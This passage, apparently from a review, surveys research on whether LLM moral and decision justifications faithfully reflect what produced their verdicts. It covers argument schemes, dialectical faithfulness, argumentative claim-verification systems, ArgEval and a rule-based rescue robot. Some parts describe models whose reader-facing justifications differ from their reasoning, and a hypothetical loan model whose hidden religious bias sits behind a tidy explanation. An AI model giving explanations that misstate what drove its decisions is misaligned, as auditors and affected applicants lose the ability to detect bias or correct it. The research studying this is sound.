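The models rarely failed on relevance and failed mostly on grounds, either in single answers or in the defence as a whole. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the models don't merely imitate moral argument in a way that fails once someone challenges a particular step. But they also cite their own related work, in which the same models did not give coherent verdicts when they had to act. A model may therefore be able to defend whatever verdict it reaches without reliably reaching the same one.

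All eight models with reasoning that the judges could score defended that reasoning better than their justifications, even though they wrote the justifications for a reader. The difference in average scores was small, between 0.008 and 0.041, and some of it may come from the procedure. Models usually can't see their earlier reasoning, so the researchers pasted it back into the conversation. A model could therefore see both texts when defending its reasoning, but only the justification when defending its justification.

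The reasoning was also up to five times as long as the justification, which may have given the judges more to credit. But length doesn't seem to explain the result. GLM 5.1 had the largest difference in length and one of the smallest advantages, and Claude's reasoning text was better defended even though it was shorter than its justification. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that text written for users tends to leave out trade-offs and ways the plan could fail, which are needed to answer a demand for adequate grounds.

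### When the scheme changes

The models used the same scheme in their reasoning text and their justification on only 58 to 80% of dilemmas. The most common scheme was value-based practical reasoning, which supports an action by the goals and values it serves. It made up about 72% of the reasoning texts and 67% of the justifications. Argument from consequences, which supports an action because its results will be good, rose from about 8% of the reasoning texts to 16% of the justifications.

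One scheme is so common that two unrelated texts would share a scheme about half the time, so Llama's 58% is not much better than chance. However, one judge model assigned all the labels, and it had to choose a single scheme for a text that might both weigh values and mention results. A slight change of emphasis could then change the label. Such mistakes would lower the agreement but would not obviously double the share of arguments from consequences. Henselmans and colleagues think models recast their arguments for readers because consequences are easier to defend in a short text. They warn that anyone who reads only the justifications will overestimate how much weight the models give to consequences.

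The warning is sound if the reasoning shows which considerations produced the models' verdicts, but the experiment can't establish that it does. A change of scheme is evidence only that the two texts differ. Either text could describe what produced the verdict, or each could describe part of it. The verdict could also have had some other cause, with both texts written to support it.

To find out, an auditor would have to derive predictions from each text. Suppose a bank's model produces reasoning that it would be unfair to penalise an applicant for the bank's own payment fault, but then gives the loan officer a different justification, that a refusal would lose the bank a good customer. The auditor can add that the applicant is emigrating next month and will close her accounts whatever the decision. This removes the reason about losing a customer but leaves the one about fairness. The auditor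 also has to check that emigrating doesn't affect the decision in some other way, for instance by making the loan harder to recover.

### What the scores leave open

The comparison requires the models' reasoning, which Henselmans and colleagues didn't have for the three best-known companies' models. OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, so they scored only its justifications. For Claude and Gemini, they had only the providers' summaries, which can misrepresent the reasoning, so an apparent change of scheme in these two models may have come from the summarising. Llama's results have a different problem, because it often didn't follow the required format, and in those cases the researchers had to treat its whole first reply as reasoning.

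Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a subject, the only judge of schemes and one of the two judges of defences. It had the highest failure rate of any subject, despite the risk that it would favour itself. GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences for inadequate grounds about as often as Claude did, so self-judging probably doesn't explain its high failure rate.

Hedging is a better explanation. Defences with weak grounds were about as long as those with strong grounds, but used words such as "might" and "perhaps" about 50% more often. Models contradicted themselves or gave up their position in only 2.1% of the scores. More often, they narrowed a claim when challenged, and the scoring treats this as weakness whether or not the challenge was good.

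In the loan example, an auditor might ask whether a fault in March can excuse payments missed in June. The right answer is that it may excuse only the March payments, though giving that answer weakens the model's case for approval. Claiming that the fault excuses everything makes the case worse, but it may make the model appear more committed. Henselmans and colleagues accept that a concession can be legitimate when the other party is free to accept or reject it. Their scores can't distinguish an honest concession from an evasion, so Claude's 54.8% doesn't show that its moral arguments were worse than DeepSeek's.

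These scores measure only the cogency of the justification combined with the model's answers to critical questions. Those answers are new text, so a model can rescue a poor justification by thinking of better reasons under questioning. An auditor could test how much this matters by having the model defend a justification that another model wrote for the same verdict. If it does equally well, its success reflects skill in argument and isn't evidence about whether its own justification was faithful.

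### Matching the argument to the model's confidence

Kotonya and Toni (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification*, propose a standard that does involve the model's behaviour. They treat an explanation as a set of arguments that support and attack one another, and call it dialectically faithful if the strength of its case matches the model's confidence:

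- at the highest confidence, nothing in the explanation rebuts the arguments for the model's answer;
- at high confidence, those arguments are stronger than their attackers;
- at low confidence, those arguments are all weak, or a stronger argument rebuts one of them.

In a simpler version, each argument either wins or loses. If the model is confident, every argument that attacks the case for its answer should itself be attacked. If the model isn't confident, at least one attacker should be left unattacked. In the original loan justification, the missed payments attack the argument from income, and the payment fault attacks the argument from the missed payments. This justification fits a model that approves the application in 95% of runs, but not one that approves it in 55%.

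Kotonya and Toni also turn the simpler version into a score. For each argument for the answer, they find the share of its attackers that are themselves attacked. They then add up these shares and divide by the number of all arguments in the explanation, including the attackers. A confident answer should score 1, but counting the attackers gives the loan justification only 1/3. Dividing by the number of arguments for the answer corrects this.

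The simpler version also has a problem with balanced reasons. If neither the income nor the missed payments has priority, the two arguments attack each other, so the argument from income defends itself. The simpler version then implies that the model should be confident, even though its reasons support refusal equally well. Grounded acceptance gives a more sensible result because it accepts neither argument.

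This standard bears on faithfulness because it compares the text with what the model does, but a match is only weak evidence that the text is faithful. A model that is confident because of an applicant's postcode can still write a well-defended argument about income. A mismatch can also mislead. The earlier model really does excuse two years of missed payments because of a fault that lasted one afternoon. If it is confident and reports that reason accurately, it leaves an obvious objection unanswered, and the standard would wrongly count the report as unfaithful. The analyst can avoid this by using the strength that the model gives each argument, but then she has to measure that strength separately. Kotonya and Toni ran no experiments, so how often such cases arise is unknown.

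### Whether a model upholds its own reasons

An objection can also concern how the reasons fit together. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, asked four models whether texts were toxic and why, then questioned them about their reasons. They first asked whether the list of reasons was complete. If a model had called a text toxic, they next asked whether each reason was enough by itself, because a single threat makes a text toxic however polite the rest is. If it had called the text non-toxic, they left out one reason at a time and asked whether the others were enough. The model should then have said that more was needed, because a text is non-toxic only if nothing in it is harmful.

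Their scores combine the content of an answer with how confidently the model generated it. Confidence is e^(−*U*), where *U* is an average of −ln *p* over the words or word fragments in the answer. *p* is the probability the model gave each one, and those that matter more to the meaning count for more. The score for whether one reason is sufficient is

*w* × *C* × (1 − *I*).

*C* is the model's confidence in its reply. The weight *w* is 1 if the model replies that the reason is enough, 0.5 if it expresses doubt and 0.1 if it replies that the reason is not enough. *I* is higher when the model adds new reasons and is confident in them.

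The models gave relevant reasons but often didn't uphold them. Llama 3.3 70B treated its list of reasons as complete more than 90% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 40 to 60% of texts, but still added more reasons at least 80% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.36 on whether single reasons were sufficient, and the other three models averaged between 0.04 and 0.10. Ministral 8B did best at treating every reason for non-toxicity as necessary, but only because it nearly always asked for more reasons, whatever its verdict. These models are small or old by current standards, and the method requires access to word probabilities, which rules out many proprietary models.

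Low scores on single reasons may also result from Mothilal and colleagues' assumption that each reason for calling a text toxic is enough alone. Reasons can accrue, so three mildly contemptuous remarks may together make a text toxic when none would alone. A model's answer that one of them is not enough may then describe its verdict correctly, but it would still lower the model's score. The assumption would often be wrong for loan decisions too.

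Mothilal and colleagues distinguish their measure from faithfulness. It is closer to a test of cogency, because it compares the model's reasons with an ideal argument. It bears on faithfulness only when a model's statements about its reasons conflict. If a model describes its list of reasons as complete and then adds one that it describes as having mattered all along, one of those descriptions is wrong about how the decision was made.

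An auditor can learn more from the model's answers by testing them. Suppose she asks whether the payment fault would still justify approval if it explained only two of the nine missed payments, and the model answers that it would then refuse. That answer is a prediction she can check with a counterfactual test, whether or not it strengthens the justification. If the model still approves in that test, its answer was wrong about how it decides, even if it was reasonable as banking policy.

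## Systems that compute the decision from the stated reasons

A model's decision may not depend on the reasons it states, so an auditor has to test whether it does. Some researchers avoid this problem by building systems in which a language model or a person supplies the reasons and an ordinary program computes the decision from them, as in the systems that use an ASPIC+ component to resolve conflicts. The explanation is then a record of the computation that produced the decision.

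### Arguments with scores

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that judges whether a claim is true. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, then scores each between 0 and 1 for how compelling it is. A fixed formula called DF-QuAD combines the scores, and the system answers "true" if the result is above 0.5.

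If the arguments on one side have strengths *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ, their joint strength is

1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…(1 − *v*ₙ),

or 0 if there are none. Let *s* be the joint strength of the supporting arguments, *a* that of the attacking arguments, and *b* the claim's starting score. The claim's final strength is

- *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*) if *s* is at least *a*;
- *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*) if *a* is greater than *s*.

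In one example, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model scores the supporting argument, that his works were controversial, at 0.85 and the attacking argument, based on a lack of precise historical records, at 0.70. With a neutral starting score of 0.5, the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575, so the answer is "true".

Arguments can have their own attackers and supporters, and the program calculates the strengths of these first. Suppose a model scores an applicant's steady income at 0.6 as an argument for a loan and her missed payments at 0.7 as an argument against it. Approval then has a strength of 0.45, so the bank refuses. If the payment fault attacks the argument from missed payments with a strength of 0.9, that argument drops to 0.07 and approval rises to about 0.77. The model's written justification left unclear whether the fault cancels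 the missed payments or only weakens them, but this can be determined from the score. A strength of 1 would cancel them completely, and a lower strength only weakens them.

The formula also allows accrual, so two supporting arguments with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 have a joint strength of 0.8. But adding a supporting argument can never weaken a case, so the formula can't represent the runner for whom heat and rain together are no reason to stay at home.

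Freedman and colleagues tested the system on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. They compared it with asking the model directly and with asking for a chain of thought. One version of the system gave every claim a starting score of 0.5, and another used the model's confidence in the claim. The table shows the accuracy of two OpenAI models from 2024, with one argument on each side.

| Model and claims | Direct question | Chain of thought | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, model's own start |
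|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, multi-step reasoning | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

Across all eight models, the version with a neutral start was less accurate than asking the model directly in 21 of 22 comparisons. The version that started from the model's own confidence stayed within five points of asking directly in all but one comparison, where GPT-3.5 lost ten points on the medical claims.

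The second version recovers most of the accuracy by using a number that the arguments don't explain. Freedman and colleagues give the Kepler claim a final strength of 0.75, not 0.575, and the formula produces 0.75 only if the claim started at about 0.71. The model therefore already rated the claim as more likely true than false, and the two arguments added only about 0.04. The attacking argument would have had to be about 0.29 stronger than the supporting one to reverse the answer. A reader who sees only the arguments and the answer could easily think that the arguments determined the answer.

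### Corrections that carry over to later cases

A user who disagrees with the system can change a score or add an argument, and the program recomputes the answer. In one example, lowering the score of a fallacious attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5 corrects the answer from "false" to "true". Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never weakens the claim, and raising the score of one on the other side never strengthens it. A user arguing with a chatbot has no such guarantee.

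However, correcting the strength of one attacking argument changes nothing if another attacker has a strength of 1, because the joint strength of the attack is then 1 whatever the other strengths are. A different formula, the quadratic energy model, avoids this by satisfying a stricter version of the guarantee.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web tool with a slider for each score, but a correction there applies only to the case on the screen. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system in which corrections also apply to future cases. ArgEval prepares its arguments before it receives any case. A language model reads policy documents, lists the available options, and writes scored arguments for and against each one. Each argument has a formal condition for when it applies.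 For a particular case, the model only has to extract the relevant facts. A program then removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met and applies DF-QuAD to the rest. If a bank used ArgEval and a loan officer corrected the score of an argument about missed payments, the correction, even if mistaken, would affect every later applicant to whom the argument applied.

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using 360 invented patients. They took the correct answers from rules that an oncologist had helped develop and had reviewed. Without ArgEval, the model gpt-oss-20b gave the correct answer 87.8% of the time. Eight versions of ArgEval built with the same model scored between 44.3% and 84.9%. With Qwen3-30B, accuracy was 86.3% without ArgEval and between 62.8% and 88.2% with it. Accuracy with ArgEval therefore depends heavily on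 the settings, and someone who has no cases with known answers to test them on could easily choose a bad version.

They then took a version that scored 80.1% and corrected its reasoning about one patient, for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. The arguments for high-dose radiotherapy had outweighed sound arguments that a lower dose suits elderly patients, so they adjusted the arguments' scores. The arguments about surgery were right, but the model had not identified that a tumour in the thalamus met the conditions for the arguments against operating, so they clarified the descriptions of two of the facts it had to extract. These changes raised the score across all 360 patients to 87.8%, level with the model on its own.

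Part of this gain may come from how accuracy was measured. A treatment's strength had to be at least 0.5 to match "recommended" and at most 0.5 to match "not recommended", and the correction moved high-dose radiotherapy to just below 0.5. But a separate measure of how well the system ranked the treatments also improved, from 0.965 to 0.978 out of 1. The system's designers made the corrections themselves, so other users might gain less from correcting a single case.

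### Agents that learn defaults from correction

Researchers have applied the same idea to systems that act. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An agent that learns this way from human feedback can justify its decisions only by reporting that they maximised the reward, as Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) point out in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) therefore give the agent a default theory like Horty's, which determines the actions it may choose from.

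Their example is a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. The robot can also knock people off the bridge by walking into them. It has two defaults:

- ρ₁: someone is on the bridge → wait
- ρ₂: someone is in the water → rescue them

At each step, a program collects the relevant facts and checks whether any single move is consistent with both waiting and rescuing. If none is, it adds the fact that the robot can't do both. It then computes the proper scenarios, selects one, and permits only moves that fit all of that scenario's conclusions. The robot chooses the permitted move that is best for delivering the package.

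Suppose one person is drowning and another is blocking the bridge. If neither default has priority, each forms a proper scenario on its own, as in the Nixon diamond, and the program picks one at random. If it picks ρ₁, the robot may make any move except stepping onto the bridge. An observer can then tell the robot that it should have carried out a rescue because a person was drowning. The program adds a default from that reason to that action, unless it already has one, and ranks it above every default in the scenario it had picked. Here that gives ρ₁ < ρ₂, so the robot will go to the rescue the next time this happens.

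In the reason model of precedent, a decision and its stated reason also establish priorities, but only over opposing reasons. The robot's program also lowers the rank of defaults unrelated to the conflict. If the scenario had included a default to keep the package upright, the correction would have ranked rescuing above that too, although nobody had compared them. Baum and colleagues leave open what to do when people give inconsistent corrections. Their theory also has no defaults that exclude others, so the robot couldn't learn that something cancels a reason, as the payment fault does.

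Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, simulated the robot, replacing the duty to wait with a duty not to push anyone. In 1,000 test runs, it always delivered the package. Someone fell into the water in 631 runs, and the robot carried out a rescue every time. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times and detected a conflict between its duties in 44 runs, so the pushes seem to have resulted from the priority it had learned.

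A rival agent that learned from a combined reward for deliveries, rescues and not pushing anyone did better. Someone fell into the water in 874 of its 1,000 runs, and it rescued them every time without pushing anyone. It had apparently learned how long people stayed afloat, so it waited for the bridge to clear before going to help.

Dargasz regards this as overfitting, because the rival relied on details of one simulation. In another test, Dargasz changed where people fell in, and an agent of the rival type made only 61 rescues in 791 runs where someone needed rescuing. But the robot with defaults did badly too, making 99 rescues in 396 such runs, because the neural network that carried out its rescues had also learned the old location.

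*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026), co-written by several of the robot's designers, has since applied the approach to a therapy assistant that uses a language model.

### What the construction guarantees

Freedman and colleagues compare their system to a decision tree, whose rules faithfully explain its decisions because the tree decides by following them. The comparison is sound for the last step, since the formula computes the answer from the scores. But a language model writes the arguments and scores them, and its scores may depend on something the arguments don't mention.

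Suppose a bank uses the version with a neutral start, and an applicant has a steady income and one missed payment. The model gives the arguments from income and from the missed payment the same scores as in the Kepler example. A second application differs only in mentioning that the applicant attends a mosque, and the model gives the argument from income a lower score.

| Application | Steady income | Missed payment | Strength of approval | Decision |
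|---|---|---|---|---|
| no mention of religion | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.575 | approve |
| mentions a mosque | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.475 | refuse |

The second applicant's explanation includes both arguments, their scores and the correct arithmetic, but not the applicant's religion, which changed the decision. An ordinary model's justification can leave out religion in the same way. In this system the bias enters through a score instead of directly at the final decision, but the applicant is no better able to see it.

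How a system scores its arguments can greatly affect its accuracy. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl et al., 2025) compared four scoring methods using the same formula. On the claims about common misconceptions, with a neutral start and one argument on each side, the system was right 75% of the time when GPT-4o mini stated its confidence in each argument directly. When a program estimated the confidence from how much ten generated texts differed in meaning, the system was right 51% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Both methods produce explanations of the same form, so a reader couldn't tell from an explanation which method was less accurate.

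Asking the model directly was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in all 36 of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons. But they note that models can be overconfident and biased when they evaluate their own answers. The scores in Freedman and Toni's experiment also often missed the decisive attribute.

These systems let an auditor find where an error occurs. If she deletes the mention of the mosque from an application to an ordinary model, she learns only whether the decision changes. In the example above, she can also see that the score for income rises by 0.20 while the score for the missed payment stays the same. The bank can then correct the score, or have the model score each argument without seeing the rest of the application. For a bank that carries out such checks, this may be worth losing a few points of accuracy. If nobody checks the scores, the bank loses that accuracy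 and gains little more than a convincing explanation.

ArgEval prevents this bias because it fixes the scores before it receives any application. Religion could still affect the decision if the model extracted facts differently, for example by recording one applicant's income as steady and another's identical income as irregular. The auditor can check for this by comparing the extracted facts with the application.

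A system can compute its decision from its stated reasons even when those reasons are bad. In one of Dargasz's tests, every run began with one person in the water and another blocking the bridge, and the person in the water had a 30% chance of drowning at each step. The robot always put the rescue first. It completed a rescue in only 413 of 1,000 runs and pushed people off the bridge 450 times. Its defaults accurately explain why it put the rescue first, but they leave out the chance that the rescue would succeed, so someone who knew the odds might well reject that priority.

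The robot can also fail to do what its reasons require. It learns from the simulation whether someone is on a bridge, but it relies on a neural network to estimate which moves would push them off. Dargasz trained the robot on a map where a person blocked the left of two bridges, then moved the person to the right bridge. The network didn't recognise the new danger, so the robot pushed people off 438 times in 1,000 runs without detecting any conflict between its duties. The fault was in the network, so correcting the defaults would not have helped. After Dargasz retrained the network, the pushing stopped, but the robot completed only 586 of 1,000 deliveries because it kept heading for the blocked bridge. It completed all 1,000 after Dargasz also retrained the network that planned its route.
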